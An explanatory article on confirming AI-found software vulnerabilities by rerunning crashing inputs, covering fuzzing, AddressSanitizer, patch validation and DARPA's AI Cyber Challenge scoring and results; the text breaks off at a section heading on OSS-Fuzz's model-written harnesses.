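# AI-found software vulnerabilities that can be confirmed by rerunning them

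## What a crashing input proves

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to do harm, such as by reading private data or taking control of a machine. A "bug" is any flaw, harmful or not. Security researchers have looked for vulnerabilities by hand and with automatic tools for decades. In recent years, AI systems built on large language models have begun to find them too, in widely used software.

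Many of these AI findings come with a proof of concept (PoC), an input or short program that triggers the claimed vulnerability. If the visible effect is a crash, or an error report from a testing tool, the PoC is a crashing input. Anyone who has the code can rerun the PoC independently of whoever supplied it and see whether the program fails. This is particularly useful with AI, because a language model can also write a fluent, detailed account of a flaw that does not exist, and even an expert needs time to notice. A crash on one's own machine does not depend on the finder's honesty or competence. It does not show how much the flaw matters or whether a proposed repair works, and answering those questions usually takes far more work than the rerun.

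### A toy program and its harness

Crashing inputs are most useful in C and C++, where programmers manage memory by hand. A program requests a block of a certain size from a region of memory called the heap. The language doesn't stop the program from writing past the end of the block. The following C function reads a record from a file. The first byte of the file gives the record's length, and the function copies that many bytes into a 16-byte block, called a buffer.

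```c
int parse_record(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size < 1) return -1;
    size_t len = data[0];            // length, as given in the file
    if (len > size - 1) return -1;   // file is shorter than it claims
    char *buf = malloc(16);
    for (size_t i = 0; i < len; i++)
        buf[i] = data[1 + i];        // nothing keeps i below 16
    int result = use_record(buf, len);
    free(buf);
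    return result;
}
```

A file with a length byte of 5 or 16 causes no trouble. With a length byte of 32 and 32 bytes of content, the last 16 bytes land outside the buffer. An ordinary build may show no immediate sign of this. The extra bytes may fall on unused padding, or they may damage a neighbouring block and make the program fail much later in an unrelated function.

Fuzzing is a way of finding such files without reading the code: a tool runs the program on great numbers of generated inputs and records which ones make it fail. The fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that feeds each input into the code under test. For the toy function the harness is almost empty:

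```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_record(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

According to LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual for a fuzzer that comes with the Clang compiler, a harness must tolerate any input, whether empty, huge or malformed, and should behave as deterministically as possible. The fuzzer changes sample files at random and records which parts of the code each new file reaches. It keeps any file that reaches new code and changes it further. The manual's example is a function that fails only on the three characters "HI!". Guessing three exact bytes at random would take about 16.8 million tries on average (256³), but the last entry in the sample log before the crash is for run 1,832. The fuzzer needs far fewer tries because each correct character opens a new branch, and the fuzzer builds on the file that opened it. After the crash, it saves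 the input that caused it to disk.

A language model can produce the same kind of file in a different way. It can read `parse_record`, notice that nothing compares `len` with 16, and write the byte 32 followed by 32 arbitrary bytes. In larger programs this takes several attempts. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model drafts an input, runs it and receives data on which code the input reached. One case involves a flaw in a disassembler, a tool that turns machine code back into readable instructions. Inputs meant for the faulty code, which handles the TIC30 chip, could end up in the code for a different chip, the TIC4X. Coverage data from the failed run revealed the mistake, and the model corrected the constant that selects the chip. Someone who receives the finished file doesn't need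 to know how it was made, because they can run the program on it and see whether the program fails.

### How a sanitizer catches the overflow

A memory error often has no immediate effect, so testers build a version of the program with a sanitizer. This tool stops the program and reports an error when the program breaks a rule, for example by writing outside a buffer. The most widely used sanitizer for memory errors is AddressSanitizer, which Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012) described.

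AddressSanitizer sets aside one byte of "shadow" memory for every 8 bytes of the program's memory. A shadow value of 0 means the program may use all 8 bytes, a value k from 1 to 7 means it may use only the first k, and a negative value means it may use none. AddressSanitizer also replaces `malloc`, the function that allocates heap blocks, with a version that surrounds each block with forbidden memory called a redzone. The toy program's 16-byte buffer therefore has two shadow bytes, both 0, with negative values on either side.

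The compiler then inserts a check before the program's reads and writes. For a write of one byte at address A, whose shadow value is k, the check raises an error if

k ≠ 0 and (A mod 8) + 1 > k.

The toy program's first sixteen writes, to positions 0 to 15, pass because k is 0 at each position. The seventeenth goes to position 16, where k is negative, so the program stops before any damage occurs. The check is exact to the byte. If the buffer were 13 bytes long, its second shadow value would be 5, and a write to position 13 would raise the error because 5 + 1 > 5.

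In the 2012 tests, AddressSanitizer's checks slowed programs by 73% on average. LLVM's current manual, *AddressSanitizer*, lists a typical slowdown of a factor of two and advises against using the tool in production software. According to the manual, the program exits at the first error because memory corruption leaves it in an inconsistent state, which could make later reports misleading. It exits with a non-zero code that a script can detect, so large numbers of AI findings can be graded automatically.

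### The rerun, step by step

Google's *Reproducing OSS-Fuzz issues* sets out the procedure for bugs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Every issue comes with a file that holds the exact bytes that went into the harness. The developer builds the project with the sanitizer named in the issue and runs the harness on that one file. For the toy program, with the 33-byte file saved as `record32.bin`, two commands are enough:

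```
clang -g -fsanitize=fuzzer,address parser.c harness.c -o parser_fuzzer
./parser_fuzzer record32.bin
```

When the harness program is given a file this way, it runs the file and stops, without fuzzing. The sanitizer would report a heap buffer overflow caused by a one-byte write immediately after a 16-byte block. It would also list the line with the faulty write, the function calls that led there and the line that allocated the block. A developer can use these details to check whether the crash matches the flaw the finder described, since a file can crash a program for unrelated reasons.

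If a fixed version exists, the developer builds that too and runs the same file again. If only the old version crashes, the crash is linked to the code that changed. If both versions crash, either the fix failed or the crash has another cause, possibly in the harness or the build. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this comparison to decide which known vulnerabilities to include in its collection. The PoC had to produce a sanitizer error in the old code, the patch (the code change meant to remove the flaw) had to apply cleanly, and the PoC had to produce no sanitizer error afterwards.

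The result deserves confidence because the finder does not supply the source code, the compiler or the sanitizer. If the finder wrote the harness, that part deserves less trust, since a faulty harness can cause a crash in sound code. A developer also has reason to run a stranger's file in an isolated environment. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research that found hundreds of malicious or fake PoCs on GitHub.

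A rerun that doesn't crash is harder to interpret. Google warns that some bugs appear only in a 32-bit build or only in a 64-bit build. Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even bugs with detailed instructions failed to reproduce more than half the time unless compiler flags, library versions and operating system matched exactly. Their own automated system started with 898 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that had a sanitizer report available, and it successfully built, reproduced and patched only 200. Most of the other 698 were presumably real. Each verified case cost $0.87 on average, so a rerun is cheap once the environment is right. To reproduce the environment, OSS-Fuzz distributes its build set-up in a container, a packaged copy of the system in which the crash first occurred.

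### "Some input" and "every input"

The claim behind a finding is modest. It is that there is some input on which the program breaks a rule:

∃x ∈ X : V(P, x)

Here P is the program, X is the set of all inputs that the harness can pass to it, and V(P, x) means that P breaks a rule when it runs on the input x. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one". The file `record32.bin` makes P break a rule, and one such input is enough to prove the claim, even though the toy program handles countless other files correctly and nobody has read the rest of its code.

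A patch comes with a much larger claim. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, define a patch as a fix that resolves the vulnerability "while preserving functionality". Written out, with P′ for the patched program, this is

∀x ∈ X : ¬V(P′, x)  and  ∀x ∈ L : P′(x) = P(x)

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ¬ means "not". For a patch, V is the particular rule violation it is meant to remove. L is the set of legitimate inputs, those the old program handled correctly, and P(x) is what the program does with x. In words, no input triggers the flaw any longer, and everything that used to work still works the same way.

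Three patches for the toy program show that a rerun has little bearing on this claim. The line `if (len > 16) return -1;` before the copy is a correct repair. The line `if (len == 32) return -1;` is useless because 238 of the 239 dangerous lengths still overflow the buffer, but it stops `record32.bin` from crashing, so the rerun looks the same as for the correct repair. A patch that makes the function return −1 immediately for every file would pass a rerun of any crashing input, but the program would no longer read any records.

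More tests help, but they cannot prove that a repair is correct. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different records of exactly 16 bytes, too many for any test suite, and many real programs accept inputs of unlimited length. An argument about the code does establish that the repair is correct. After the new check, `len` is at most 16, so `i` never exceeds 15. This argument takes a moment in a ten-line function, but in a large program somebody has to trace the value through dozens of functions to the buffer.

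No tool can determine the set L from the program. Suppose some users have records of 20 bytes. The maintainers could reject those records, cut them off after 16 bytes or enlarge the buffer. Any of these changes would stop the sanitizer from reporting an error, but which one is right depends on what the program is for.

Rerunning a crashing input can confirm that a flaw exists, but it can't confirm that a patch has made the code safe. Desai and colleagues, working with 203 known vulnerabilities, report 32 cases in which the flaw their system triggered was also present in the patched version. Whether each was an incomplete repair or a separate flaw nearby, the official patch had not made the code safe. Zhang and colleagues describe how the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge ran every patch against the crashing inputs from all teams, not just the team that wrote it. This is a better test,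 but it still covers a finite number of inputs, and wrong patches can pass it. Lee and colleagues had two members of their team, each with more than five years of security engineering experience, inspect the patches by hand, partly to make sure that none had simply deleted the vulnerable code.

A single crash is enough to show that a patch has failed, but no number of reruns without a crash can disprove a reported vulnerability, because the next input file might trigger it.

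Both formulas depend on the sanitizer to determine V, and here too a positive result is much more reliable than a negative one. Serebryany and colleagues wrote that AddressSanitizer has no false positives, after fixing several kinds found during development. They also mention low-level code that reads out of bounds on purpose, for which the Chromium browser needed an exemption only once. The LLVM project still expects no false alarms in general, except from one optional feature that checks containers such as C++ vectors. Because of these exceptions, an alarm from AddressSanitizer is strong evidence but not quite proof.

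A run that doesn't crash proves less than one that does. If a program has a 100-byte block and writes to position 500, the write can jump over the redzone and land inside another valid block, where the sanitizer won't detect it. The sanitizer can also miss the use of a block after the program has released it, if the program has allocated and freed a lot of memory since then. V covers only the rules that the sanitizer checks. A flaw that shows one customer another customer's invoices breaks no memory rule and causes no crash.

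### Crashes that occur only sometimes

So far the toy program has behaved the same way on every run. Many programs vary between runs, for example because they use several threads whose order changes, draw random numbers, or read the clock. Serebryany and colleagues note that if one thread uses a block of memory while another releases it, AddressSanitizer may detect the error but is not guaranteed to.

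Suppose that a file crashes the program with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent of one another. A single run then misses the crash with probability 1 − p, and n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of seeing at least one crash is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an input crashes a program in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one crash in 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. But 100 runs quickly become too few as crashes get rarer. Chromium's *Reproducing Crashes from ClusterFuzz*, a guide for the browser's developers, has them run each file 100 times in case the crash is slightly unreliable. ClusterFuzz is the system that runs the fuzzers and files the reports.

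| Crash probability per run | Chance of a crash within 100 runs | Runs needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.4% | 90 |
| 0.01 | 63.4% | 459 |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 4,603 |

The assumption that the 100 runs are independent may be wrong, because they take place one after another inside one process. If the crash depends on something that is fixed when the process starts, such as the random placement of the program in memory, the runs succeed or fail together, and it is better to restart the program for each run.

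An unreliable crash is mostly an inconvenience when confirming a bug, because even one crash in 100 runs shows that the bug exists. It is a bigger problem when testing a patch, because even the one known input can't clearly show whether the patch works. If the input had a 1% chance of crashing the old version on each run and the patch does nothing, 100 runs will still pass without a crash 36.6% of the time. To judge how strongly a series of clean runs supports the patch, a developer has to know roughly how often the old version crashed.

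Chromium's ClusterFuzz generally does not report crashes that it cannot reproduce reliably, but if one occurs often enough, it may file a report labeled "Unreproducible". The developer can then attempt a fix based on the recorded function calls and check the crash statistics a couple of days later. If the crash does not recur for a while, ClusterFuzz closes the issue as "Verified". That label overstates the evidence, because the crash's frequency is unknown and it may still return.

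### What a rerun leaves open

Even a crash that occurs every time has been observed only in a test build, through a harness. The harness for the toy program calls `parse_record` directly. In the real product, that function might be reachable only through another that rejects records longer than 16 bytes. The bug would still be worth fixing in case someone later removes that check, but no attacker could use it today. Test builds can also differ from the product on purpose. LLVM recommends a build mode that turns off features that hinder fuzzing, such as checksums. If a file crashes such a build, the shipped program may still reject it until someone corrects its checksum. To tell whether an attacker can reach the code, you have to know how people install the program and who can send it files.

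It is just as hard to tell how much harm the bug could do. AddressSanitizer stops the program at the first bad write, so a rerun never shows what would have happened next in an ordinary build. Sixteen bytes chosen by the attacker and written past the end of a heap block might overwrite something that lets the attacker run code, or they might land on padding and do nothing. Its report contains hints, such as whether the program was reading or writing and how far outside the buffer it went. Judging severity from them usually requires studying what lies next to the buffer in memory or trying to build a working attack.

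A rerun also doesn't show whether the flaw is new. The toy program has one bug, but any length from 17 to 255 triggers it, with any content. Because libFuzzer names each crash file after a checksum of its bytes, that one bug can fill a directory with files that all look different. ClusterFuzz automatically shrinks each input to a smaller one that triggers the same crash, which for the toy program is 18 bytes at minimum. This makes the files easier to compare, but separate bugs can cause crashes on the same line, and one bug can cause crashes on several lines. Someone still has to check the result against earlier reports, some of which may be private.

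Finally, the sanitizer's report shows where the program broke the rule, which may not be where the programmer made the mistake. In the TIC30 disassembler that Desai and colleagues use as their example, the crash occurs in a function that copies a fixed number of characters into a buffer, but the calling function had made that buffer too small. A developer could stop the crash by shortening the copy, but that might cut off the end of a register name. The description of the original bug points to the buffer's size in the calling function, some way from the line where the sanitizer stopped.

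## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: a competition scored by rerunning

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair software vulnerabilities without human help. A system earned points for a discovery only if the organisers could rerun its crashing input and see the program fail. The competition therefore tested, on a large scale, whether AI findings can be graded by rerunning them. Rerunning was enough to judge most claimed discoveries, but it was less useful for deciding which crashes came from the same flaw or whether a warning about the code was false.

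Forty-two teams competed, and seven reached the final. DARPA announced the results in August 2025. Each finalist had built a "cyber reasoning system", a program that combines language models with fuzzers and other analysis tools. The systems ran for about 143 hours, during which the teams had no access to them. Each system had a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in credits for commercial language models.

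The organisers built the challenges from real open-source projects, such as the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Of the 53 challenges, Zhang and colleagues leave out five that had no harness and earned no points. The other 48 came from 24 repositories of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in these repositories, 40 in C and 23 in Java. They modelled most of the flaws on historical ones but wrote them by hand, so that a language model could not recall them from its training data. Eight of the challenges had no planted flaw, so only real flaws could earn points there.

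In 16 challenges, a system had 12 hours to search an entire codebase. In the other 32, known as delta scans, it had six hours to find flaws that a change to the code had introduced or exposed.

### What counted as a vulnerability

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that lets an input crash the program through one of the supplied harnesses. Unlike the usual meaning, this includes crashes that would be of no use to an attacker and excludes any flaw that no harness can reach, however dangerous it is. Some of the planted Java flaws don't damage memory. In a path traversal, for example, a crafted file name gives an attacker access to files outside the intended folder. Java sanitizers can stop the program when this happens, so these flaws also show up as crashes.

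The organisers called a crashing input a proof of vulnerability (PoV). A system submitted the input's bytes with the names of the harness and the sanitizer, and the organisers' servers tried to reproduce the crash. The crash had to recur reliably, and a PoV scored no points if the fault was only in the harness.

### The scoring

Besides PoVs, the systems could submit patches and verdicts on reports from static analysis, a type of tool that looks for suspicious code without running it. They could also submit "bundles", which linked a PoV, a patch and a report that concerned the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues give the points and the reasons for them:

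| Submission | Points | Reason for the weight |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | 1 to 2 | It demonstrates a flaw but leaves the repair to the developer |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | It solves the developer's problem |
| Verdict on a static-analysis report | 0.5 to 1 | It is useful, but partly a matter of opinion |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | A correct link saves the developer investigation, and a wrong one wastes time |

The first three ranges reflect the time of submission. A PoV was worth 2τ points, a patch 6τ and a verdict τ, where

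τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time).

An immediate submission earned full points, and one at the deadline earned half. For verdicts, the clock started when the organisers sent out the report. Before the final, DARPA (2025) announced that it had deliberately given patches threefold weight to prioritise them, and that points decayed over time to encourage fast work.

A correct bundle with a PoV and a patch earned half of their combined points. A correctly linked static-analysis report added 1 point if the bundle also held a PoV, 2 if it held a patch and 3 if it held both. The maximum was therefore ½ × (2 + 6) + 3 = 7. If any link was wrong, the bundle lost points. Zhang and colleagues give −7 as the minimum, but DARPA's formula sets the points for the report to zero when a link is wrong, so the largest possible loss was 4. A failed patch scored nothing, so a bundle that was wrong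 for that reason lost at most 1 point. Of the 99 bundles submitted, eight were wrong, seven of them because the patch had failed.

Finally, the organisers multiplied the points for each challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of accurate submissions among those that counted as either accurate or inaccurate. Suppose that in a 12-hour challenge a system submits a PoV after three hours and a working patch after four, and bundles them correctly. It earns 1.75 points for the PoV, 5 for the patch and 3.375 for the bundle, or 10.125 in total. If it also submits one useless patch, r falls to 0.75 and the system loses only 0.04 points. With nine useless patches, r falls to 0.25 and it loses about 3.2 points. The formula tolerates the occasional wrong guess and punishes a flood of them.

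PoVs that did not reproduce and patches that fixed nothing counted as inaccurate. Duplicate PoVs did not affect accuracy, and they were useful to the organisers, who tested each patch against every team's PoVs. This testing also gave teams a reason to attack each other's patches. Trail of Bits, a New York security company that reached the final, built its system to look for PoVs that might break rival patches, according to its *AIxCC finals*, a comparison of the seven systems based on interviews with the teams.

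The final scores, with the accuracy multiplier already applied, were as follows:

| Team | PoVs | Patches | Verdicts | Bundles | Total | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | $75,400 |
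| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | $7,800 |

The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for PoVs but finished sixth because a bug in its software held back its patches. Theori lost second place through inaccurate submissions. Before the final, it decided to allow up to two patches without a PoV for every patch based on a confirmed PoV. According to Team Atlanta, three of Theori's patches without PoVs were correct. But Theori lost 16.3 points to accuracy penalties, more than any other team, and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues blame its aggressive strategy, and suspect that it also generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

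The ranking is a poor measure of how good each system was at finding flaws. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems stopped working partway through the final, while Team Atlanta's kept scoring until the end. Zhang and colleagues think a system that used only basic techniques but ran reliably would have finished in the top three. Their assessment is not independent, because co-author Taesoo Kim led Team Atlanta, but it is unflattering to the winners.

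### Two ways to a crashing input

All seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel. A fuzzer does better when it starts from good sample files, so five teams had collected samples from public databases and matched them to the harnesses. Six teams had language models write new samples. If a fuzzer got stuck at a condition it could not satisfy by chance, a model could read the code and write an input that met it. The models usually wrote a short Python script to generate the file, which makes it easier to get lengths and checksums right.

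Five teams also used models to try to trigger crashes directly. A typical system first used a model and static-analysis tools to list suspicious places in the code, then discarded the unlikely ones. An agent, a language model that can use tools and act over many steps, then tried to write an input that would cause a crash at each remaining place. It could check which code its last attempt had reached, and in some systems it could use a debugger. Some teams split the job between one agent that tried to reach the suspicious code and another that tried to make it fail.

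Most of the systems passed the model's failed attempts to the fuzzers, since a file that almost triggers a crash may need only a small change. In some systems, the fuzzers also passed back inputs that reached the suspicious code without crashing it.

The teams differed widely in how they produced their PoVs. Trail of Bits, writing before it had seen its rivals' code, reported that Fuzzing Brain produced about 90% of its PoVs through direct reasoning by models. The team ran thousands of agents at once to make up for their unreliability. Rerunning makes this workable, because a system can discard any guess that does not crash the program. Lacrosse and 42-b3yond-6ug relied on fuzzing for their PoVs.

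### What the models added to plain fuzzing

To find out how much of this required AI, Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on the same challenges. They made three attempts, giving each harness 16 processor cores and up to six hours. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java.

The conditions favoured the fuzzers. Zhang and colleagues ran them only on harnesses that led to a planted flaw, whereas the competing systems had to divide their resources among up to 55 harnesses in a single project. The organisers had also made most of the flaws in some projects, including Wireshark, easy for a fuzzer to find, because they wanted to test patching and deduplication there. Even so, more than half of the planted flaws could be found without a language model.

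The competing systems found 22 planted flaws that plain fuzzing had missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen were in delta scans, where the change showed which part of the code to examine. Other cases required an input with a complicated structure, such as a PDF with an embedded form or an XLSX spreadsheet. In others, the program decoded or decompressed the input before passing it to the faulty code. Random changes to a compressed file usually just make it unreadable, but a model that has read the code can write the dangerous content first and then compress it.

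Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of this improvement. They could not trace individual discoveries to specific techniques, because the competition logs were incomplete and each system combined several methods. Their best evidence is Fuzzing Brain, which added only language models to parallel fuzzing and found several of the flaws that fuzzing had missed.

Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws, so they must have missed two that plain fuzzing could find. Another seven were found by neither the systems nor plain fuzzing. Two of those seven were in curl, and triggering them required the input to pass through cryptographic calculations that the models repeatedly got wrong, including AES encryption in one case. In the PDF library PDFBox, a single harness led to six planted flaws that made the program run too long or use too much memory. Once a system had triggered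 the easiest of these, the program kept timing out before the fuzzers could explore further. Repairing that flaw first would have let the fuzzers continue, but no system tried this during the search.

### Why the published totals differ

DARPA first reported that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), the figures given in programme manager Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. DARPA later found that there had been only 63 planted flaws, and Zhang and colleagues also count 63. DARPA's corrected announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), keeps the numbers found and patched but raises the shares to 86% and 68%. One sentence of the announcement presents 68% as the share of the discovered flaws that the systems patched, but it is the share of all 63 planted flaws. The systems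 patched 80% of the flaws they discovered (43 of 54).

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025 DARPA counted 18, six in C and 12 in Java, along with 11 patches. Maintainers had independently found and patched one of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues, writing in February 2026, list 25 real flaws in ten projects, ten in C and 15 in Java, and say that the systems patched 12. Neither source explains the difference. The organisers had a list of the planted flaws, but the total for real ones depends on how analysts group the crashes. Later analysis may have split some groups or confirmed more cases.

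The list of 25 also indicates how serious the crashes were. In 14 of the 15 Java cases, the program ran out of memory or of stack space, which it uses to keep track of function calls. Such a flaw may let an attacker shut down a service, but it does not by itself expose data or give control of a machine. Four of the ten C cases are integer overflows, in which a calculation produces a number too large for its type. These can be harmless or lead to a memory error later. The clearest memory errors are a heap buffer overflow in a curl challenge and a stack buffer overflow in Wireshark. The rules did not require a working attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, so the results do not establish how many of the 25 an attacker could have exploited.

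### When the same input gave different results

Some systems discarded valid PoVs because they did not rerun them the way the organisers did. One planted flaw was in systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux computers. It was a double free, an error in which the program releases the same block of memory twice. The PoV crashed the program only on its second execution. The organisers ran inputs 100 times by default, so they would have seen the crash. Systems that ran the PoV only once missed the crash and discarded it.

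Unlike a random crash, this one presumably happens because the first execution leaves something in the program's memory that makes the second fail. If so, 100 runs in one process will reveal the crash, but restarting the program before each run will hide it every time, even though restarting helps with some random crashes. A PoV therefore needs to include the input, the number of executions, and whether they must share a process.

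The choice of sanitizer could have the same effect. One flaw planted in the video decoder dav1d was an integer overflow, which AddressSanitizer does not check for. The crash appears only with UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which detects operations whose results the language does not define. Only Trail of Bits' system handled this flaw successfully.

Other failures occurred before the systems could run anything. PDFBox's build downloaded its own copy of the fuzzer Jazzer and bypassed the one the systems had installed. Wireshark's build produced 47 harnesses of 455 megabytes each, which could fill a machine's disk or memory. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the missed fuzzable flaws to practical obstacles like these, and few to an inability to detect the flaw.

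### One flaw or many

A rerun can confirm that two inputs crash a program, but it doesn't settle whether they reveal the same flaw. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single planted flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. It compared PoVs by a hash, a short code calculated from the input's bytes, so it treated files that differed by even one byte as separate discoveries.

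The other teams compared the crashes themselves, using the sanitizer's error type and the stack trace, which is the list of function calls that led to the crash. Theori and Fuzzing Brain then asked a language model to group the PoVs that seemed to have the same cause. Comparing crashes can lead to the opposite error, in which different bugs are counted as one. The organisers had planted five heap buffer overflows in the function `json_parse_ex` of the proxy program shadowsocks-libev. The resulting crashes differed only in the line number, so systems that grouped crashes by function merged all five into one.

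Adding line numbers to the comparison would separate these five, but it would also count a single flaw more than once if it can crash the program on several lines. No fixed level of detail works for every program. A maintainer could also reasonably treat these five as one bug, because the organisers had repeated the same mistake in five places. Some systems recognised the pattern and wrote a patch that fixed all five together, so three teams received credit for repairing overflows for which they had no PoV.

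DARPA combined the comparison of crashes with "designed-patch deduplication", which used the organisers' own patch for each planted flaw, something the teams didn't have. This method applies a single patch to the original program, reruns every PoV, and assigns those that no longer crash to the flaw that the patch repairs. A patch that is too broad will merge separate flaws, while one that is too narrow will miss some PoVs for the same flaw. A newly discovered flaw has no such patch at first, so the developer has to understand its cause before counting the crashes that share it.

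The rules penalised merging separate flaws more than failing to recognise duplicate PoVs. A system that missed duplicates lost computing time but no accuracy. If it merged separate flaws, it lost the points for each one it left out, and for any patch and bundle that might have followed. The safest policy was therefore to submit anything that looked new, and all seven teams submitted their PoVs as soon as they could. Outside the competition, whoever receives the duplicates has to spend time on them.

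### Reports that a rerun cannot refute

During the final, the organisers sent the systems 13 static-analysis reports in a standard format called SARIF. Each described a supposed flaw at a particular place in the code and came without a PoV. Eight were valid and five were false. A system had to label a report "correct" or "incorrect" based on the specific flaw and location it described, so a different flaw nearby did not make the report correct.

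A PoV can prove that a report is valid, but no rerun can prove that a report is false, because a system that finds no PoV may not have searched well enough. Some reports are still easy to dismiss, for instance if they name a file that does not exist, and several systems checked for this.

Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain based their verdicts mainly on PoVs, labelling a report "correct" when a PoV matched it and usually giving no verdict when none did. Fuzzing Brain also sometimes let a language model confirm a report. This approach was cautious, but it meant the teams could never earn a point for identifying a false report. Trail of Bits' system gave only one verdict in the final. Team Atlanta's gave eight, two of which were wrong because it had matched false reports to PoVs that caused real crashes but weren't evidence of the flaws described.

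Other teams let a language model judge the report directly. 42-b3yond-6ug's system got ten of the 13 verdicts right, the best result in the final, and Shellphish's got nine. These scores are weak evidence of skill. A system that labelled every report "correct" would have been right eight times, and one that guessed at random would have had a 13% chance of getting at least nine right. The test included only five false reports, too few to establish how well models recognise false alarms.

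Theori's system initially labelled a report "incorrect" if the report matched none of the suspected bugs in its database, and changed the verdict if new evidence appeared. Each change lowered the system's accuracy, because only the last verdict could score and earlier ones counted as inaccurate.

### What $152 paid for

DARPA put the average cost of a "competition task" at about $152. It compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for vulnerability reports, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the $152 as the average cost of finding and patching a vulnerability, but in Carney's slides it is the cost of one successful PoV, patch, verdict or bundle. A system that proved a flaw, patched it and bundled the two had three successes, which would cost about $456 at the average rate.

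The $152 figure probably also includes duplicates. Carney reports that the seven teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and the accuracy rates they report imply that about 430 were correct. Each distinct success would then have cost about $830.

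Spending per flaw is more relevant to a buyer. Team Atlanta's system spent $103,300 and proved 43 distinct flaws, or about $2,400 each. Theori's spent $31,800 and proved 34, or about $940 each. Both figures include spending on patches and verdicts, and both cover planted flaws, many of which were easy to find. They exclude the development of the systems, for which DARPA gave each team another $100,000 in cloud computing, and the work of designing the challenges and reviewing the patches. Even with these additions, the running costs were low for searches of codebases this large. But a bounty generally pays for a vulnerability that is new and matters to the company, while DARPA's $152 figure covers successes that may be neither new nor important to a company.

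### The systems after the competition

All seven teams had released their systems as open-source software by September 2025, according to DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast with the organisers and the top three teams. DARPA and its partner, the health research agency ARPA-H, set aside $1.4 million to encourage the teams to use their technology in critical infrastructure. Each team could earn up to $200,000 of this in steps of $10,000. Trail of Bits released a version of its system that runs on a laptop.

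In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues still saw considerable barriers to wider use. The systems had run on large cloud clusters and cost hundreds of dollars per challenge, while a small open-source project may have only one machine and almost no budget. Projects would also need access to language models and a way to fit the results into their existing work. Georgia Tech's OSS-CRS project has begun to address these barriers by giving the systems a common framework. Some former competitors have built MDASH, a vulnerability-finding system at Microsoft.

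By February 2026, Kudu Dynamics, which helped organise the competition, had reported all the real flaws from the final to the affected projects, with help from two organisations that specialise in open-source security. It was still working with maintainers on the flaws that had no patch.

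## Google's OSS-Fuzz: AI-written test harnesses and false crashes

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge supplied every harness and drew the target projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. A project's developers normally write its OSS-Fuzz harnesses, but since 2023 Google has also used language models to write them. These generated harnesses have exposed old flaws in well-tested code, but they can also call a function in a way that no real program would. The resulting crash recurs on every rerun even though the library has no flaw.

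### The automatic cycle

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016. It now covers about 1,300 projects, which Google selects because they are widely used or important to IT infrastructure. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Purdue University and Google, reports that OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs by May 2025.

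A project joins OSS-Fuzz by supplying harnesses and build instructions. Google's servers then build the project, and ClusterFuzz fuzzes it continuously. When an input causes a crash, ClusterFuzz shrinks the input, compares the crash with earlier ones and sends a report to the project's developers, without anyone at Google having to read it. The developers fix the code in their own repository. ClusterFuzz then reruns the input on a new build, and if the crash is gone, it adds a comment and closes the issue.

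Under Google's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines*, a report becomes public after 90 days or when the fix comes out, whichever is earlier. Developers can get up to 14 more days if they tell Google before the deadline that a patch is due within those 14 days.

Developers have good reason to take crashes seriously when they come from a harness the developers wrote or accepted, because they have already agreed that its calls are reasonable. Nobody has yet approved the calls in a harness that a language model has just written.

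### Harnesses written by language models

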